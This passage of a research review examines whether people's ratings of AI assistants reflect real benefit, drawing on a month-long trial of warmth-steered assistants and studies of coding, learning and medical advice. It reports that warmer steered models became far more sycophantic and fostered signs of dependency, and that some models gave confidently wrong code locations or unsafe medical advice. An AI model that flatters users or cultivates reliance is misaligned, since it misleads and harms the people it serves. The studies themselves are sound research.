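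Before typing anything, people with the oversold models rated their intelligence at 5.46 on average, while people with the undersold models rated it at 4.79. The averages for usefulness and ease were 4.21 and 3.96, respectively. With experience, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap narrowed but did not close, though they did not test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance.

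If some of the gap did survive, that is striking because the oversold group was using weaker models on average, since a model can be oversold only if a stronger one exists. If the final ratings had followed capability alone, the undersold group should have given the higher ones.

GPT-5 scored the work people produced, and each step up in the model's true tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model as better had no statistically significant effect (0.14, p = 0.28), though a sample of 162 people can't rule out a modest one.

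On the initials task, the model's description changed how people worked. People given an oversold model sent more, shorter messages, often just asking for another attempt. Those given an undersold model wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. The initials task always came last, so the difference could be due to the open-ended work or to an effect that grows over a session.

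Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect expectations more than performance. They found that feeling the model had met their expectations and growing more confident in working with it both predicted how people's impression of it changed, whereas the quality of their work did not. But the link with expectations is not surprising, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your impression of it improved.

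The lack of a link between ratings and quality is also weaker evidence than it seems, because quality was hard to measure. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another no better. Such noisy scores can hide a real link. The comparison between the three descriptions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

The conclusion also applies to some kinds of rating more than others. Morabito and colleagues extend it to the votes behind public leaderboards, but voters on Chatbot Arena and in HUMAINE don't see the models' names, so reputation can only affect those who recognise a model from its style. In contrast, people who give a thumbs up or down, a satisfaction rating or a recommendation score know which product they are rating and have often seen its advertising. If ratings rise after a company launches a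 new version with a large advertising campaign, some of the increase may have come from the campaign.

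## A month-long trial of warmer and cooler assistants

The UK trial that supplied the three sliders tested a single design change. Kirk and colleagues made warmer and cooler versions of an assistant and randomly assigned each person to one. Their paper first appeared on 1 December 2025. In a revised version, the two main studies total 3,534 people, two more than in the original.

A "warm" assistant here means a relationship-seeking one, which invites a social bond, for instance by mirroring the user's emotions. A "cool" assistant is relationship-avoiding and keeps to the role of a tool.

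### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues did not simply instruct the assistant to be friendly. They altered its internal calculations with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that each recalculate them. A steering vector is another list of numbers of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer while the model is writing, which tilts every answer in a chosen direction without retraining the model:

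new activations = h + λv

Here h is the model's own activations, v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = 1 the researchers add the full vector, and the model writes warmly. At λ = −1 they subtract it, and the model writes coolly. At λ = 0 they leave the activations unchanged. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find v, the researchers needed examples of both manners. They had three language models write test cases and a fourth screen them for quality. This produced about 16,000 pairs of answers, each pair giving a warm and a cool reply to the same message. Training then searched for the v that makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, across the pairs:

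−log σ( dβ · [ log( P(warm | h + dv) / P(warm | h) ) − log( P(cool | h + dv) / P(cool | h) ) ] )

The first fraction is how many times more probable the vector makes the warm answer, and the second is the same for the cool answer. The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the model can depart from its original behaviour. The value of d switches at random between 1 and −1. When d is 1, the quantity shrinks if adding the vector favours the warm answer, and when d is −1, it shrinks if subtracting the vector favours the cool one. Training therefore finds a single vector that makes the model warmer when added and cooler when subtracted. Kirk and colleagues chose a version that acts on the 31st layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

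The researchers steered the model instead of using written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can override instructions during a conversation. They tested this by simulating users who asked for a different manner halfway through, with requests such as "act more like a tool". Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. This test used λ = ±1.5, beyond the range of the trial, so participants may have had slightly more influence over their milder versions.

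Within the trial's range, steering left most scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose steadily with λ, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Because warmer assistants were also more sycophantic, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Where the ratings below change with warmth, people may have been reacting partly to agreement and praise.

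### Who talked about what

Kirk and colleagues randomised the type of topic and the assistant's memory as well as its warmth. About half of the participants had emotional conversations, choosing each day from 25 topics on health, career and relationships. The other half had political conversations, choosing from 25 questions about UK policy, and the assistant argued for the policy in question. Separately, half of the participants had an assistant that used summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the rest each conversation started afresh. With five levels of warmth, two kinds of topic and two kinds of memory, there were 20 combinations of about 100 people each.

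Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the last session. Kirk and colleagues collected 37,556 answers to each slider, 94% of the 39,920 they would have had if everyone had attended all 20 sessions. People were no more likely to drop out with one version than with another, so the differences between versions are unlikely to be explained by dissatisfied people leaving.

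In the other main study, 1,506 people had a single session, followed by a second survey five weeks later. This gives a rough picture of what happens to people over a month without the daily conversations. The picture is rough because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, although they recruited for both from the same pool.

### More engaging, no more helpful

Kirk and colleagues compared warm with cool assistants by subtracting the average rating at the two settings below zero from the average at the two settings above it. Warmth raised engagingness ratings by 7.40 points out of 100 and likeability ratings by 5.44. It raised helpfulness ratings by 0.22 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each side of the comparison had about 800 people, who answered all three questions together on the same kind of slider. If warmth had affected helpfulness ratings nearly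 as much as the other two, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

This is good evidence against a complete halo effect. The correlations in HUMAINE could not show whether one existed, but this trial varied the assistants' warmth and measured how ratings of other qualities changed. People liked the warm assistants more and found them more interesting, but did not rate them as more helpful. In *Vibe Check*, by contrast, the best-liked personality also seemed the most intelligent. Participants in the UK trial judged the same assistant daily instead of once, which may have helped them separate its manner from its help.

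Warmth could also have made the help worse, by replacing advice with sympathy or by agreeing too readily, while a halo effect raised the helpfulness rating enough to offset the loss. It would be a coincidence for the two effects to cancel so closely, but the trial can't rule it out, because nobody checked whether the assistant's advice was sound or its arguments accurate.

### Why moderate warmth did best

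Likeability, engagingness and attachment all peaked at moderate warmth. A straight line can't describe a peak in the middle, so Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve that included λ² and λ³ as well as λ.

The simplest explanation is that people find strong warmth excessive. An assistant that behaves like a close friend during a ten-minute debate about policy may seem false or presumptuous. In *Vibe Check*, the travel assistant with the most expressive personality also lost to a more moderate one, and some caregivers who rated medical answers complained of too much empathy.

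The peak may also come from averaging over people with different tastes. Before the conversations began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what an ideal assistant would be like and how acceptable they found human-like AI. A cluster analysis, which groups people by the similarity of their answers, sorted 56% into "enthusiasts" for relationship-seeking AI and 44% into "sceptics". If the enthusiasts' ratings rose all the way to λ = 1 while the sceptics' fell from λ = 0 onwards, the average could be highest at 0.5 even if hardly anyone liked 0.5 best. The researchers' main results held when they controlled for group. That control accounts for one group giving higher ratings overall, but not for the groups preferring different amounts of warmth.

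A loss of competence at the warmest setting is a less likely cause, since the test scores barely moved within the trial's range.

Whatever the reason, a company that adjusted this assistant to please the average user would choose moderate warmth, which was also the level at which users became most attached.

### Getting used to it

At the start of the month, the warm versions led the cool ones by about 11 points on engagingness. Then ratings of the warm versions drifted down and ratings of the cool ones drifted up. The two drifts, of 0.17 and 0.19 points a session, together closed the gap by 0.36 points each time. There are 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, so the final lead was about

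11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 11 − 6.84 ≈ 4 points

The average of the first and last leads is 7.6, close to the overall difference of 7.40, so the figures fit together.

This is habituation, with people tiring a little of a warm assistant and coming to mind a cool one less. If they had instead been running out of favourite topics, ratings of every version would have fallen, but ratings of the cool ones rose. The assistant did not become less warm either, because the steering stayed the same throughout. Chen and colleagues inferred from harsher votes on Chatbot Arena that people judge an assistant against what they are used to. The trial supports that idea more directly, because it followed the same people using an assistant whose warmth was fixed.

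A company that compared the warmer and cooler assistants on the first day would have seen a lead more than two and a half times as large as the one that remained after a month. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. But people may adapt more slowly over time, and nobody measured the gap after the twentieth session.

Mood followed a similar pattern among people in the emotional conversations, who rated how they felt before and after each one. On average, they felt 2.89 points better after talking to warm assistants than after talking to cool ones. The benefit of warm assistants shrank by 0.12 points per session. The benefit of cool assistants fell by 0.04 points per session, which could have been due to chance.

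### Signs of attachment

Kirk and colleagues grouped the answers to the Friday statements about the assistant into four measures:

- Separation distress: feeling sad that the week's conversations were over.
- Reliance: wishing to talk to the assistant about problems between sessions, and having used its information or advice.
- Self-disclosure: feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts.
- Perceived understanding: feeling connected to the assistant and understood by it.

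Separation distress, or sadness at the conversations ending, grew over the month, while people's sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.70 points a week. The fall was steeper for warm assistants. Kirk and colleagues' estimates imply a loss of roughly 2.2 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.2 at the coolest.

Some of the sadness participants reported late in the trial may have been about the end of the study. Sadness was measured with only one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, participants could expect more conversations on Monday, but on the fourth, the conversations were over for good, and so was a paid activity that 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed.

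The researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the assistant and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took up participants' own time for no extra money. In the month-long study 43.9% chose to say goodbye, against 28.0% after a single session. The month-long group was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to do so. Kirk and colleagues describe it as twice as likely, but that is the ratio of the odds. Those who said goodbye had also reported more separation distress, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9 for those who left.

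People may say goodbye to an assistant out of politeness or curiosity. Many participants with the coolest assistant also chose to say goodbye, which is why warm and cool versions did not differ significantly overall. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these participants wanted to see how such a tool-like system would respond. Afterwards, 15.8% felt more negative towards the coolest assistant, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other setting.

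Warmth also moved the average answer 14.48 points towards "friend" on a slider from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". This was one of the largest effects in the trial, though most participants still saw the assistant as a tool. After a month with a warm version, people also rated AI assistants in general as seeming more conscious, by 11.01 points. These shifts make the ratings harder to interpret, because people may expect different things from a friend than from a tool.

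### Wanting more AI company

Before and after the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". Those with a warm assistant ended 5.83 points higher than those with a cool one, after adjusting for their initial scores (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). Emotional conversations raised scores by 7.37 points compared with political ones. A single session with a warm assistant had no detectable effect on scores a month later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) found a quicker change in separate experiments, where people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

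People may not act on these stated intentions. But warmth and topic were randomly assigned, so their effects are better evidence than a survey of people who already use AI for company. A third of the participants had used AI for company in the previous year, and 4% did so every day.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that attachment could lead people to seek more AI company, which would then deepen the attachment. Their evidence for this cycle is weaker. People who reported more separation distress also expressed a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but an earlier liking for AI could have caused both. Participants who were already heavy users scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI, and 19.9 points higher on the wish for future companionship.

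People who began the month with worse social health, a measure based on loneliness and social contact, found the assistants less engaging but ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship. A company that looked only at engagingness ratings would conclude that its assistant appealed least to some of the people most likely to return to it for companionship.

### When liking falls and wanting rises

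In addiction research, "liking" is the pleasure something gives and "wanting" is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues borrowed this distinction, using ratings of likeability and engagingness to measure liking, and separation distress to measure wanting. Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, summarized the result in a talk on the day the paper came out, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, as "liking decreases while wanting increases".

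That is a fair summary of the averages for warm assistants, but not of most individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Participants most commonly came to like the assistant more and want it more. Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.4% whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signals of dependency.

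Some people would fall into that group even if liking and wanting were unrelated. Liking fell for 42.5% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%, so about 29% (0.425 × 0.682) would show both by chance. The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together, as one would expect of an ordinary pleasure. The table also counts only the direction of a change, so someone who enjoyed the assistant slightly less and missed it slightly more counts as much as someone with large changes.

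Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 20 people given a warm assistant instead of a cool one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. The figure was one extra person in 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and one in 12 for warm assistants in emotional conversations compared with cool assistants in political ones. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, though the harm here is a pattern in people's answers. They used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase and make significance easier to reach. The result for topic (p = 0.037) would probably not have been significant with the usual two-sided test.

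Falling ratings also complicate the figure for warmth. Ratings of warm assistants started high and drifted down, so more of their users came to like them less. Even if warmth had no effect on wanting, this would have moved people from the top row of the table to the bottom one and enlarged the dependency group. In a separate analysis that accounted for how much each person's liking and wanting changed, Kirk and colleagues again found a wider split between the two among people with warm assistants, emotional conversations or both. That analysis deals with the problem of tiny changes, but habituation would widen the split too.

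The words "attachment" and "dependency" also suggest more than the trial measured. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review, led by the psychologist Onour Impram, of 12 earlier studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that none of the studies had shown true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffer when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' Friday statements cover suffering at separation well, but the other three loosely or not at all. Dolan explains that problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite harm. The trial could not detect any of these because the researchers set the number and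 length of the conversations. It therefore offers early warning signs, and finding out whether addiction follows would require a study of people using an assistant freely.

### No effect of warmth on mental health

Any lasting benefit people got from a warm assistant might have appeared in the questionnaires at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into a score for emotional health, which mainly covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, and a score for social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people.

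Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 on social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but they make it unlikely that a month with a warm assistant substantially improved either for the average participant. The assistant's memory made no detectable difference either.

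Warmth raised likeability by 5.44 points, close to the six points that praise added in the invented example of Ash, Birch and Cedar. In that example, users solved fewer tasks with the higher-rated version. In the real trial, warmth had no measurable effect on well-being. A developer would have been right to take the higher ratings as a sign of more enjoyable conversations, at least at first, but not of better mental health.

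### Emotional and political conversations

Conversation topic, unlike warmth, affected both helpfulness ratings and emotional health. Participants rated emotional conversations slightly more likeable than political ones, by 2.08 points, but less helpful, by 4.34 points. After a month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17). That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 46th people in a line of 100 ordered from worst to best emotional health.

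| Measure | Warm compared with cool | Emotional compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability rating | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpfulness rating | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.37 |
| Emotional health | −0.02 SD (not significant) | −0.09 SD |

In both comparisons, helpfulness ratings matched emotional health at the end of the month better than likeability ratings did. Helpfulness ratings barely changed in the comparison where emotional health barely changed, and they fell in the one where emotional health was lower. Likeability ratings rose both times, and so did the wish for more AI company.

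This is an inference from only two comparisons of group averages. The helpfulness question also means different things for different topics. An assistant that argues for a policy supplies facts and reasons that a listener can call helpful straight away, but it takes longer to find out whether advice about a marriage or a job helped. People might therefore rate emotional conversations as less helpful for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

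A better test would be whether, within the emotional group, the people who gave higher helpfulness ratings also improved more. Kirk and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could try this. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because people whose month is going well for other reasons may give higher ratings.

People relied more on the assistant in emotional conversations, even though they rated those conversations as less helpful. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points on average, and the gap grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. The gap in self-disclosure, another attachment measure, more than doubled over the same period. The higher reliance is partly explained by the questions, since one measure of reliance is whether the person acted on the assistant's advice that week, and a talk about sleep or a difficult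 boss offers more to act on than a debate about taxes.

The emotional conversations may not have done any damage. Kirk and colleagues compared each group with people who had discussed the same kind of topic once and had no further sessions. Emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations better after a month of political conversations, but no different after a month of emotional ones. The researchers therefore describe the emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

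That interpretation depends on a non-randomised comparison between studies. It also doesn't explain why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health. A short, paid daily routine may do people good whatever they discuss. If so, the emotional conversations would have cancelled out that benefit, which is closer to harm than to a missed opportunity. The size of the political benefit is also doubtful. The comparison with single sessions implies a gap of about 0.16 between the two topics, but the randomised comparison within the month-long study found only 0.09. Some of the excess probably reflects chance differences among the people who had one session.

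### How far the results reach

The assistant ran on a model that Meta released in 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A newer model might give emotional advice that people rate as more helpful and that does them more good. It might also be better at forming a bond. Kirk and colleagues scored the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was becoming more common, so the behaviour they tested also occurs in released models.

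Other features of the trial could have made attachment look weaker or stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Conversations lasted only five to ten minutes, which left little time for a bond to form. But participants were paid, so they kept talking to assistants they might otherwise have abandoned. Each week they also did extra tasks with the assistant, including discussing whether they would continue with the study. That discussion might have affected how they felt about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues have reserved the results of these tasks for another paper.

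The lack of choice may matter most for the results on well-being. Participants could pick a subject from the menu, but the researchers decided whether it would be emotional or political and expected a conversation every weekday. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* found that such support is better only for people who choose it. Someone who turns to an assistant on a bad night, and stops when it no longer helps, may get more from it than someone assigned to discuss their feelings every weekday.

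## Ratings compared with task results and learning

Researchers can mark the results of some tasks, such as code that must pass a test, a maths exam, or symptoms that doctors have already assessed, unlike the conversations in the UK trial. Several studies have set such tasks, but only some asked people to rate the assistant. Others instead asked people how much time they had saved or how much they had learned, and those answers help to show whether people can accurately judge how much they benefited.

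### Coding help that people rated

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could, and used hidden tests to check whether each solution worked. A control group worked without AI help and took an average of 400 seconds per task. Everyone else had help from a language model, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the person types. Afterwards they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

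| Model | Helpfulness rating | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 6.9 | 60 seconds shorter |

CodeLlama-34b got the lowest rating, although its users were faster than the control group. The smaller CodeLlama-7b got a higher rating but saved its users no time. Among people who used the chat versions, those with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

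Four models are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The experiment tests the claim that assistants with higher average ratings help their users more, and a single model whose rating doesn't match its usefulness is enough to break the pattern. Both GPT models had higher ratings than both CodeLlama models, and both saved time. Each version of a model was also tested with only about 25 to 35 people, and only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with the control group. It would be fairer to say that the ratings were roughly right for three of the four models and much too low for the other.

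The programmers' comments suggest why. Of those who used CodeLlama-34b for autocomplete and answered a question about improvements, 54% complained that its suggestions lacked context, for instance because they were in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% and 28% for the other two autocomplete models. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. The delay irritated people but had no significant effect on their performance.

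In the same experiment, people rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although the two groups performed about equally well when they used the same type of model. A company that switched from autocomplete to chat would have seen its ratings rise and might have wrongly inferred that its users were working faster. Chat may have had other benefits, such as explaining the code, that task times don't measure.

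### Agreement with wrong answers

A hidden test can show whether a short program works. Much professional work has no such test, and users find it harder to notice an assistant's mistakes there.

In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to judge whether a medical records system met non-functional requirements (NFRs). These are demands on a whole system, such as that it keep data secure. The requirements came from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the system was iTrust, which was built for testing. The programmers then rated how far they agreed with Copilot's verdict, its reasoning and the part of the code it identified, on a scale where 3 meant "agree" and 4 was the maximum. Two experts had already answered the same questions.

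| Part of Copilot's answer | Programmers' average agreement, out of 4 | Match with the experts, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

One requirement was that the system have a procedure for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to the file for resetting passwords, which does something different, and the participant strongly agreed with it.

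The accuracy score for reasoning measures how closely Copilot's explanation resembled the experts' in meaning and wording, so a correct explanation in different terms could get a low score. The score for location is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what Copilot named was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it named) and can't be higher than their average. Precision was 0.151 and recall 0.142, so the F1 score should be no more than about 0.147. The reported score is higher, which suggests an error unless the researchers calculated the figures from different sets of answers. If it is an error, correcting it would widen the gap between agreement and accuracy.

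The gap is strong evidence that programmers trusted Copilot too much. It is weaker evidence about whether their ratings tracked accuracy, because they could have agreed with nearly everything and still have agreed a little more with the correct answers, which averages cannot show.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues examined what predicted satisfaction with whole Copilot conversations. They applied the PARADISE method to 32 conversations, starting with 21 possible predictors and removing the least significant until three remained. Satisfaction was lower when Copilot's replies were longer and when more of its turns supplied information, and higher when it took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor removed (p = 0.134). The researchers conclude that being correct did not drive satisfaction.

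With 32 conversations, even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest link. The measure of task success averaged 0.95 and reached 1.80, which is puzzling because κ, the measure of success in the PARADISE formula, cannot exceed 1. An average that high is also hard to reconcile with Copilot's poor match with the experts, so the measure may not capture whether Copilot was right. The number of turns that supplied information was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of turns (r = 0.981), so people may simply have been less satisfied after long conversations, rather than disliking too much information as Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues suggest.

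### Developers' estimates of their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who knew their code very well, unlike the programmers who checked iTrust, who were new to its code. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

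Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers were reasonably good at forecasting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. Developers find out how long a task took when they finish it, and years of this should improve their forecasts. But they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary work doesn't correct a mistaken belief about how AI affects the time a task takes.

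The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and more of it writing requests, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. However, when Becker and colleagues asked experts to predict the result, those in economics expected a time saving of 39% and those in machine learning expected 38%. Most of these experts had presumably never worked on the projects, so a feeling of ease can't be the whole explanation, and people may simply have expected AI to help.

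That expectation was reasonable. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server 55.8% faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues point out that this was a very basic, self-contained job, whereas their developers worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code. Someone who has seen AI speed up small jobs may assume it does the same for large ones.

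Becker and colleagues compared AI with no AI, rather than one assistant with another, and did not ask developers to rate any assistant. The trial therefore doesn't directly test any of the three claims about ratings. But a helpfulness rating is partly a judgement of how much better off the user is, and these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

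METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people. Participants who ran several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

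Developers who believe that AI speeds them up may therefore be right by now, but perhaps not about how much. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be honest, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display very quickly when the project hardly needed one.

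METR has some reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. But only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and it did not measure any respondent's productivity. To METR's knowledge, only the 2025 trial has compared developers' estimates with measured gains for the same people on the same measure, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current tools.

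### Finishing an exercise and learning from it

A student who uses AI for homework can see that the homework is done, but can't tell whether they have learned anything until they have to work without the AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured how well nearly a thousand high-school students did in each maths session, first on practice problems and then on an exam with no help. For the practice, the researchers randomly gave some students GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but, as KQED reports, gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbook.

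| Tutor | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 on both parts, students with GPT Base would average about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam.

A student who went by the practice grades would be right to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but wrong to prefer GPT Base to no AI.

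Students who used GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, though GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues write that these students did not think they had learned less or would do worse later. This is evidence that the students misjudged how much they benefited, since they were judging their own learning rather than the tutor. Testing the claim about design changes would also require knowing how students rated each of the two tutors, and whether those who were given hints resented it.

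In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Programmers routinely have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Half of the programmers had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI on the concepts behind Trio, what pieces of code did and finding errors.

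The AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the AI group scored much lower and saved little or no time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors of their own and had to fix them.

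Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people in the AI group had used the assistant, and sorted them by their habits:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
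| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Still, the table suggests that the same assistant may teach one person a good deal and another almost nothing, which is a problem for any claim that one assistant is more useful than another. Someone who only wanted the code written might be as happy with the assistant as someone who learned a lot.

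### Choosing what to do about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions where a mistake could be dangerous. They gave 1,298 UK adults short patient descriptions that included everyday details and symptoms, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose from five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a health website.

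When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

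Some of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information needed for a correct answer. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, which means many people received a right answer and did not use it.

In the experiment, a model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% of their answers would have been correct, so their own judgement added very little, though some of the conditions they listed may have been their own ideas. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty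 confident".

Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, dangerous bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. A user sees only one of these answers and cannot know that slightly different wording would have produced the other.

Bean and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted language models and how likely they were to recommend them to family and friends, but reported the answers separately from the accuracy results. The experiment therefore shows that people judged medical suggestions poorly, but it did not test whether those who gave higher ratings made better decisions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms and had little to lose from a wrong answer. Someone with a real, frightening headache might read the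 reply more carefully, or might think less clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

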